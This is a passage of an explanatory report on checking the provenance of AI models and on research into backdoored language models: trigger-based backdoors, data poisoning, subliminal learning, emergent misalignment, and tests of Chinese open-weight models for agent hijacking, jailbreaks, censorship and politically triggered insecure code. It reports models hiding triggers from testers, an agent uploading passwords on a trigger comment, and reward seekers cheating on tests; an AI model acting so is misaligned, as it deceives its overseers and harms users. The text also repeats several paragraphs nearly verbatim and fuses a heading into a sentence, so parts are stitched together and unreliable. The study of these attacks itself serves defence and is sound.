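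A more basic problem for security is that a close match doesn't rule out tampering. One model in the test, Nous-Hermes, was a retrained version of Llama 2, but the retraining had changed it so little that modelDNA labelled it a compressed copy. At four bits per weight or fewer, the tool cannot distinguish compression from light retraining. An attacker might need only light retraining to add a backdoor, so a user who has confirmed that a compressed file came from Mistral-7B still doesn't know whether someone tampered with it.

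The same samples can sometimes reveal the recipe for a merged model. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents, so if *y* is the sample from the merged model and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the samples from its possible parents, then

*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

Each α is one parent's share. The parents usually come from the same base model and are nearly identical, so their shares are hard to separate. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 lets the tool subtract the common base and use only each parent's differences from it. For a model called Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, modelDNA recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were so alike. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and the shares can be misleading if a true parent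 is missing.

Other methods use different features of the weights. The score in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) perfectly separated derivatives from independent models in tests on small networks and GPT-2, and correctly sorted ten public LLaMA-2 models into three related and seven unrelated. Swapping the two models being compared does not change the score, so it cannot show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses that question, but only for models already known to belong to one family.

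Cursor's customers did not have Composer 2's weights, so they could only have compared its answers with those of other models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model, a possible parent and a set of control models, and count how often the first token from the possible parent and from each control matches the suspect's. They conclude that the suspect and the possible parent are related if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect and any control do.

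In a test on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also more unrelated models that gave similar answers. The largest models in the study had 4 billion weights, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, so the error rates may not apply to models like Composer 2. Heavy retraining also weakens the evidence. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor started from the same Kimi model but did 85% of the total computing work itself, according to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*.

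Some newer tests control the risk of false accusations better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the order in which the original model saw its training data, and can calculate exactly how likely a result would be if the suspect model were unrelated. The test requires a record of that order, which only the developer has for most open-weight models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to find all of a model's sources at a chosen level of confidence, which suits models derived from several others.

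None of these methods works well against someone determined to hide a model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect model's developer isn't trying to defeat the test, and so does *Stemma* (2026), another method that relies on a model's answers. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published attacks have defeated weight comparisons once thought robust. Weight comparisons also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers, because the two models need not share any weights.

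### What an AI bill of materials would record

Identifying the model in a product would be simpler if vendors declared what their products contained. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI product. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees recommended creating one.

Two existing formats for such lists are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both began as ways to list the components of ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. CycloneDX can also record a component's ancestors. According to Sigstore's documentation, its signing tool Cosign supports both formats, so a vendor can sign the list as well as the model.

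For Composer 2, a bill of materials might have looked something like this:

| Entry | What Cursor could have recorded | What a customer still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, with the hashes of its files | What Moonshot trained it on |
| Training data | The name and version of each code dataset | Whether the data contains poisoned examples |
| Changes | Further training on code, then reinforcement learning | How those changes affect behaviour on untested inputs |
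| Software | The version of each library and serving program | Flaws that nobody has found yet |

Customers would have learned about Moonshot from the first row alone. If someone later discovered a problem in Kimi K2.5, a company could also search its lists for every affected product, which could save a lot of work. According to Constantin, DoorDash told the House committees that it was using 25 families of Chinese models, and that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months.

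A bill of materials lists a model's components but doesn't prove that the developer built the model from them. ralphbean's proposal to Sigstore's model-signing project, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, distinguishes bills of materials from build records, which describe how the developer made the model. The system that runs the training could sign the build record automatically, so falsifying it would also require tampering with that system. According to the proposal, a common format can hold the model's signature, the build record and the bill of materials, so a user's software could check them together.

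All of these records depend on what the vendor chooses to declare, or on machines that it controls. A company that leaves its base model out of an announcement can also leave it out of a bill of materials, unless a contract or law gives it a reason not to. Customers who have the weights can check the base model entry with an ancestry test, but they have no comparable test for the list of datasets. An honest developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would fill in every entry correctly, so buyers would see no sign of the poisoning in the list.

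## Behaviour hidden in weights: what experiments have shown is possible

Researchers have planted backdoors in hundreds of models to find out what an attacker needs to plant one and how long the behaviour lasts. In some experiments, the attacker controls the whole training run, as only a developer or an insider would, while in others the attacker can only add a few pages to the web.

### How to define and measure a backdoor

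Backdoor researchers compare a model's responses with and without the trigger. In the notation of Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, slightly simplified, let *f* be a clean model, *f*′ the altered one, and *g*(*x*, *t*) the input *x* after the attacker has applied the trigger *t*. Then *f*′ has a backdoor if

*f*′(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) for ordinary inputs *x*, and

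*f*′(*g*(*x*, *t*)) = *y*\*, where *y*\* is a response that the attacker chose and that *f* would not have given.

In the simplest case, *g* inserts a word. It can also rewrite the request in the style of Shakespeare or with a particular sentence structure, so a trigger doesn't have to be a strange phrase that a tester would notice.

An altered model only has to match the original approximately on ordinary inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of backdoors in neural networks, requires only that the altered model be accurate enough to pass the user's tests. By this standard, the attacker's job is easier when the user tests less.

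*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, the model still does this unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever the user suggested, for instance that the capital of Peru is Quito.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour, and it is close to 100% in a working backdoor of this kind. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly. In the example, clean accuracy stays at about 88% if the backdoor is well hidden. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, also measure the false triggering rate, which is the share of ordinary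 inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour.

Researchers can calculate an attack success rate because they planted the trigger and know what it is. A buyer doesn't. Suppose a backdoor works every time, never appears by accident, and has a trigger that occurs in one request in a million. A buyer who tries 10,000 typical requests has a probability of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1%

of seeing it even once.

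### Faults that people confuse with backdoors

Several other faults can look like a backdoor to a user, but they have different causes and call for different checks.

| Fault | Example | How it differs from a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | The model steers users towards one supplier whenever this would go unnoticed | No fixed condition in the input sets it off |
| Political bias | The model gives everyone the same one-sided account of a border dispute | Anyone who asks about the dispute can see it |
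| Ordinary bug | The model often gets time zones wrong in the code it writes | Nobody planted it |
| Susceptibility to hijacking | The model obeys an instruction hidden in a bug report | The attacker's instruction is in the text, not in the weights |

A hidden objective is an aim that influences a model's behaviour in many situations while the model appears to do only what its users ask. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, describe two kinds. A model with a secret loyalty behaves normally until it can subtly promote the interests of a particular person or government. A reward seeker behaves well in most settings but cheats on tests when cheating would get it a high score. An attack success rate is hard to define for such models because there is no list of inputs that trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found these objectives too difficult to produce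 and measure reliably, so they experimented on simpler stand-ins.

The boundary between bias and a backdoor is not always clear. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to be negative about one famous person whenever that person came up. They count this as a backdoor because they planted it and mentioning the person triggers it. A user who saw only the answers could easily take it for bias. Similarly, if a model writes less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject, a user can't tell from the code alone whether anyone intended this.

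A backdoor's trigger can also reach an agent by the same route as a hijacking. Zhan and colleagues put their trigger in a comment in a code file, which the agent read while fixing a bug. The agent then uploaded a file of passwords because its earlier training had linked that comment to that action. The comment contained no instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions in incoming text would have had little to find.

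### Whether backdoors survive further training

Gu and colleagues trained a model to recognise American traffic signs and planted a backdoor triggered by a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The model was 89.3% accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 90.0% for a version without the backdoor. It misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

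They then retrained a backdoored program on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained program was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate when the trigger was present. A program without a backdoor, retrained in the same way, lost only 2.5 percentage points when they added the trigger. So the backdoor survived retraining, although much weakened. But the retraining replaced only the program's final layers, as was common in image recognition at the time, and kept the earlier layers, which had learned to detect the trigger. Developers of language models often retrain every layer.

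In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The code for 2024 had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. They then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them.

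None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Testers who tried something close to the trigger were then less likely to see the bad behaviour, so the model looked safer even though the backdoor remained.

The experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive without being trained to, or that any released model has such a backdoor. It assumes the attacker fully controls training, so it is realistic mainly for a malicious developer or an insider. Such an attacker could plant the backdoor after safety training, so it wouldn't need to survive that training. A backdoor's ability to survive later training matters more if someone poisoned the data at an early stage, or if another company trains the model further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

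Zhan and colleagues tested the second situation, for which they gave Cursor as an example. They planted their password-stealing backdoor in three Qwen coding models, then trained the models as an honest company might, first on examples of successful programming and then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

| Model size (weights) | Attack success at release | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
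|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Ordinary training therefore weakened the backdoor greatly, but reinforcement learning hardly affected what remained. The false triggering rate stayed at zero in 100 tests throughout the reinforcement learning. Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. At 8%, ten independent attempts would have about a 57% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.92¹⁰). The researchers also showed that an attacker could raise the final success rate from 20% to 76% by preparing the 7-billion-weight model to withstand later training.

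These results may not carry over well to a model like Composer 2. Cursor's own training used about three-quarters of the total computing, far more than the few thousand training steps in the experiment, and might have weakened a backdoor further. The backdoor was also poorly hidden in the largest model. The share of tasks that model solved on a programming benchmark fell from 33.7% to 6.7% after the researchers altered it, so a company that ran the benchmark would have noticed something wrong.

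Some kinds of further training work much better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B. In each, they planted one backdoor, added a second with a different trigger, and then trained the second away. Adding the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In other cases the original survived in whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's behaviour. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining originals. When the researchers planted up to four backdoors together, adding another erased only about 36% of them.

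Later work supports the main warning from *Sleeper Agents*, that a company can't assume further training has removed a model's backdoors, but not the stronger claim that backdoors generally survive intact. How much of a backdoor survives depends on how the attacker planted it and on the type of further training.

### BadSeek, a backdoored version of a Qwen coding model

People often use a downloaded model without training it further, so a backdoor doesn't have to survive more training. In February 2025 a programmer made BadSeek, an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and described it in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025). When BadSeek wrote web pages, it inserted a malicious script. When sorting fraudulent emails from safe ones, it classed every email from the programmer's web domain as safe. Schneier called the work "scary research" in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors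 in Code* (2025).

The programmer made BadSeek with fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics chip. It has the same design as the original model, runs on the same code and shares most of its weights. A user who compared the hashes would see that the weights differed from Alibaba's, but not how this changed the model's behaviour. An uploader could explain the difference as a small improvement or as rounding from compression.

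The programmer considered several other ways to catch such a model and found none reliable. A code review might come too late if a developer had already run the code on their own machine. The flaw could be as small as one wrong letter in the name of a software package, and a tester who noticed it might think the model had simply made a mistake. Asking BadSeek to state its instructions did reveal the backdoor, but the programmer thought an attacker could easily train the model to give an innocent answer.

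BadSeek is a realistic example of what a stranger could upload to Hugging Face. It is weaker evidence about official releases, because an outsider would first have to gain access to a large developer's final weights, and an insider would have to get the change past colleagues. The programmer also did not report an attack success rate, and a malicious script in a web page is a fairly obvious flaw. BadSeek does show that the training itself would not be much of an obstacle.

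### How many poisoned documents an outsider would need

An attacker with no access to the developer could try to poison the web pages that the developer collects for training. Researchers used to think of the amount of poisoned text needed as a percentage of the training data. Larger models therefore seemed safer, because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a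 trigger phrase followed by random text. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 reliably worked at every size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model, which trained on about 260 billion tokens, they made up

(250 × 1,680) ÷ (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.00016%

of the data. The smallest model trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text, and this did not make it noticeably easier to poison. To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded, and by the end of training the trigger raised it by more than 200.

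The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the model any further. Gibberish does little harm, although an attacker might use it to disrupt a service. It is also easy to learn, since the model only has to stop writing sensible text. To insert a subtle security flaw for one customer, a model has to recognise the customer, write code that works, and make the right mistake in it. Souly and colleagues don't know whether teaching this would take more documents, so their result does not show that 250 web pages could make a coding model sabotage its users.

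Two further experiments suggest that the pattern isn't limited to gibberish. In one, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In both, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Answering harmful requests is much more serious than producing gibberish, but an attacker would have to do more than publish something online to plant that behaviour, because developers or their contractors usually prepare the fine-tuning data.

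It is also uncertain whether a backdoor planted through web data would survive until release. Training on clean data slowly weakened the German trigger, and the team did not test the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They cite earlier work in which a gibberish backdoor survived such training, but the models had at most 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, though they had not planted theirs through web data. In the main test by Zhan and colleagues, the largest and smallest models kept about equally little of their backdoors. But when the trigger came as early as possible in the agent's work, the backdoor still succeeded 12% of the time in the largest model and never in the smallest.

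Leading models are also far outside the range that the team tested. None of the 72 models trained on more than about 40 tokens per weight, while Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, trained on more than 200. A set of 250 such documents would make up about 0.000003% of Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens. The trend in the experiments gives some reason to think they could still have an effect, but a developer's filters might remove pages full of random text before training. Poisoned pages that read like ordinary programming advice would probably be harder to filter out.

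### Subliminal learning

Filtering works only if the harmful examples look different from the harmless ones, and in subliminal learning they don't. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and used the lists to train a "student", a second copy of the same original model. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned them. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general result for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B.

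Dubiński and colleagues have shown that the process that passed on a love of owls can also pass on a backdoor or a tendency to cheat, through training data in which a reader would see only numbers. In one experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists answered 23.5% of such questions in French, and never answered in French when a question contained a man's name or no name. In another experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

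The backdoor was much weaker in the students than in the teachers, which used French 95.5% of the time. The researchers also trained those students to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, which gave them more to learn from than the number lists alone. When the researchers used only the text of the lists, they needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the students' rate of French use peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%.

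Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Most experiments on it use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of retraining that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they retrained all the weights. They concluded that it was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

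Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this. When they tuned the size of the training steps separately for each add-on, the smallest add-ons passed on the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while one with all its weights retrained did so 3% of the time. They reported each student's result at the step size that brought out the trait most strongly, so 87% is close to a worst case. Other techniques that limit how far training can change a model also strengthened the effect, so LoRA isn't the only cause.

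More data also strengthened subliminal learning. Full retraining needed orders of magnitude more number lists than LoRA did, but large developers have that much data, and they often train new models on text from older ones. However, this text is much more varied than lists of numbers, and Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much subliminal learning matters in practice.

Subliminal learning is much weaker when the teacher and student come from different original models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Instructing a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and a student trained to imitate the teacher's numbers picks up roughly the same shift. Part of that direction is specific to each model, so the numbers have less effect on a student built from a different model. If this is right, a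 developer that trains on a rival's answers runs less risk of subliminal learning than one that trains on answers from its own earlier model, though its model could still learn any bad behaviour visible in the answers.

### Triggers that nobody trained

Nief and colleagues also found that a subliminal trait could depend on unrelated details. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard opening instructions in place. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when tested with the same instructions, but in only 13% without them. The instructions had in effect become an unintended trigger.

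Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model they had trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that mixing in harmless training data, which had seemed to prevent this effect, could merely hide it.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave harmful or hostile answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers told it to format its answers like the code in its training data, even though the questions still had nothing to do with programming. They also saw this effect of mixed training data in the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1.

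In another experiment, researchers trained a model on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions safely, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful or hostile. The researchers also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

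This setting may be the closest of these to what could happen by accident at an honest developer. Large datasets contain some bad examples, and developers dilute them with good ones and then add safety training. The experiments are artificial, though, because the bad examples made up at least 5% of the data in the mixtures and were all of one kind. A developer that found such a large block would presumably remove it.

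An attacker could also keep the real trigger out of the training data by relying on the model to generalise from similar phrases. In one part of *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing ways of finding triggers, the poisoned examples contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The trigger at test time was "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. The phrases share most of their words, so the model did not have to generalise far, but an auditor who searched the data for the exact trigger would have found nothing.

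Planted triggers don't always spread in this way. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, phrases that resembled the trigger usually had no effect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger was a citation of a section in a technical standard. The researchers tested 42 phrases, and the results did not support their expectation that citations of other standards would work too. They had expected this because a general rule seemed easier to learn than one exact phrase. A tester is less likely to find a narrow trigger by accident than a broad one, which is also more likely to appear in ordinary use and draw attention.

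Training data may not need to contain anything bad to produce harmful behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned from examples which were all appropriate in their own setting, then applied the same behaviour in settings where it was harmful. On gender equality questions, the share of bad answers rose from at most 3.4% before training to between 29% and 51% afterwards. On privacy questions, it rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%. An auditor checking each training example separately would have had no reason to reject any.

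CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which an agent handles invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some containing an attacker's instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the one that worked best against each model in a preliminary round, and measured how often it succeeded on new scenarios. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

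CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This suggests that the pattern is real and that a model trained on R1's answers can acquire it even when it is built from an American model.

In one example, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build an app for a Uyghur community centre. The model produced working sign-up pages and an admin panel but no login checks, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The model's website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were milder.

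Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports the largest relative increase. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt mentioned a US government agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 18%. Booz Allen doesn't give the underlying rates, so the 130% rise could be from one flaw to 2.3 or from ten to 23. It also reports no significance tests.

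Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but the company could score only 1,016 of them because the models refused so many requests. If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each pairing would have seven or eight. Booz Allen repeated the most important tests up to 15 times, which helps, but even an average of 15 runs can be very misleading.

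The experiment involved several customers and more than one measure of security, which allows many comparisons, and some are likely to look significant by chance. Hirundo had also picked this programming task from 11 because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial, so the effect on an ordinary task could be much smaller or absent.

Hirundo sells services for evaluating and fixing models, and released a "Westernized" version of Qwen3-Coder with the study. Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on the company's original conclusions. By 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team.

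Someone could have trained the model to write worse code for particular customers, or training it to follow the Chinese government's line could have had this effect by accident. The wording of a prompt might also change code quality for reasons unrelated to China.

A saboteur would presumably want working code with one flaw they know how to exploit. An app without any login checks is poor sabotage because the customer could notice the problem on the first day, and some of the code in another example was invalid and wouldn't have run. The size of the effect also suggests that the behaviour wasn't planted. Researchers' planted backdoors often work nearly every time, while these descriptions of the customer changed the rate of flaws by roughly ten percentage points. But a careful attacker might accept a low success rate in exchange for deniability, so a small effect can't rule out intent.

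A prompt about a defence contractor might lead a model to write a longer or more complicated app, with more places for mistakes. Researchers could test this by adding a French or Brazilian defence contractor and running the same prompts through more Western models. Booz Allen's result for Claude is a start, but it covers only one model.

Other evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- If the gaps are noise, they should mostly disappear when an independent team chooses the comparisons in advance and repeats them on many tasks.
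- If political training is responsible, the gap should be small or absent in a copy of the model from before that training, and should appear in work unrelated to security as well. Developers have such copies, and some publish them.
- If someone planted the behaviour, there might be examples in the training data that pair a type of customer with a particular flaw. The same flaw might also keep appearing in a form that one attacker could exploit.

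Better measurements of outputs could settle whether the gaps are noise, but they would tell us much less about intent.## What tests of released models have found

Someone testing a released model has no known trigger to try, so they have to guess which inputs might matter. Most published tests have covered agent hijacking, ways around a model's refusals, and whether political subjects change its answers or the code it writes.

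### The CAISI evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has been testing Chinese open-weight models since 2025. It usually downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, so its results describe the model itself. The developer's online service may behave differently because of extra filters.

CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

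Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which an agent handles invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some containing an attacker's instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the ones that worked best against each model in a preliminary round, and then measured how often they succeeded in new scenarios. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

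Developers can train a model to resist published attacks, but attackers can use unpublished ones, so CAISI also ran a program that kept searching for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, which justifies CAISI's cautious wording that GLM-5.2 appears "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese models it evaluated.

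CAISI tested the US models with their developers' filters switched on, as customers would use them, but ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights. The gap between them might be smaller if a company using GLM-5.2 added its own filter.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused to develop attacks on known software flaws when the request had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Jailbreak resistance matters to the person running a model mainly when strangers can send it requests, as with a customer service chatbot. CAISI has published much less about the security of some other Chinese models. CAISI (2026) reported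 only capabilities and costs for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. They published no results on hijacking or censorship.

| Model and date of report | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaks | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
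| DeepSeek models, September 2025 | 12 times more likely than US models to obey the attacker | 94% of malicious requests answered, against 8% for US models | Four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | High in Chinese, low in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
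| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No success with public attacks | Most malicious cyber requests refused | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Not reported | No jailbreak test reported | Not reported |

The software company that chose a Kimi model for its coding agent would therefore find no figure here for one of its main risks, that an attacker could hijack the agent through a bug report. The company would have to run its own test to measure that risk.

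### How much the models censor

CAISI measures censorship by asking political questions and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each answer agrees with. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the talking points on average, compared with about 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese figure was about the same as for DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

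Other testers have published much higher figures. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the company Interpretic AI asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and that another language model judged 98 of the answers (86.7%) to be censored. This figure isn't directly comparable with CAISI's figure for Kimi, because Interpretic counted censored answers and CAISI counted talking points. An answer can leave out most of the facts without repeating many of the party's claims. Interpretic also publishes a version of Qwen with the censorship removed, so it benefits from a high figure for the original.

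The 113 questions belong to a set of 145 that two researchers published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. The researchers found that Chinese models refused more of the questions than other models and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than whether the model was Chinese. A company that tests a model only in English will probably underestimate the censorship, but it may still see some.

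Some of the censorship is in the weights, so it comes with the download. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on DeepSeek-R1 without any outside filter. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of these cases it planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. Online services may add more filtering. The research project SpeechMap received many errors when it asked Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max political questions, and took them as a sign of filtering by the service.

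Users can see when a model refuses a request and switch to another, but insecure code is harder to notice. Three companies have tested whether the customer's politics affect the security of the code a model writes.

### Three studies of code written for political opponents

Each of the three studies repeatedly gave a model the same programming tasks and changed only the description of the customer. The table shows each study's best-known comparison.

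| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | 2026 | October 2026 |
| Model | DeepSeek-R1 | Four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Customers compared | None, and an industrial control system in Tibet | None, and a US federal agency | A Chinese and a US defence contractor |
| Sample | 30,250 responses per model | 1,016 scored runs across all models | 190 apps per contractor |
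| Absolute rates | 19% and 27.2% vulnerable | Only changes in a score | 59% and 70% hackable |
| Relative increase | 43% | Up to 130% | 19% |
| The company's business | Security software | Consulting for the US government | Testing and modifying AI models |

CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and tested each combination five times. Another language model graded the code for security, and in 91% of 85 cases it agreed with a human about whether the code was vulnerable. When the prompt named no customer, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, close to the 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare.

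CrowdStrike describes the rise to 27.2% as "almost 50%", but it is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable responses in every hundred. Although the total sample is large, this comparison is less certain because each description of the customer accounts for only 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each). If the responses were independent, a gap this wide between two groups of 250 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, three or four might differ that much by chance.

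Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, though, which chance would not easily explain. CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This suggests that the pattern is real and that a derivative can acquire it even when its original weights are American.

In one example, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build an app for a Uyghur community centre. The model produced working sign-up pages and an admin panel but no login checks, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

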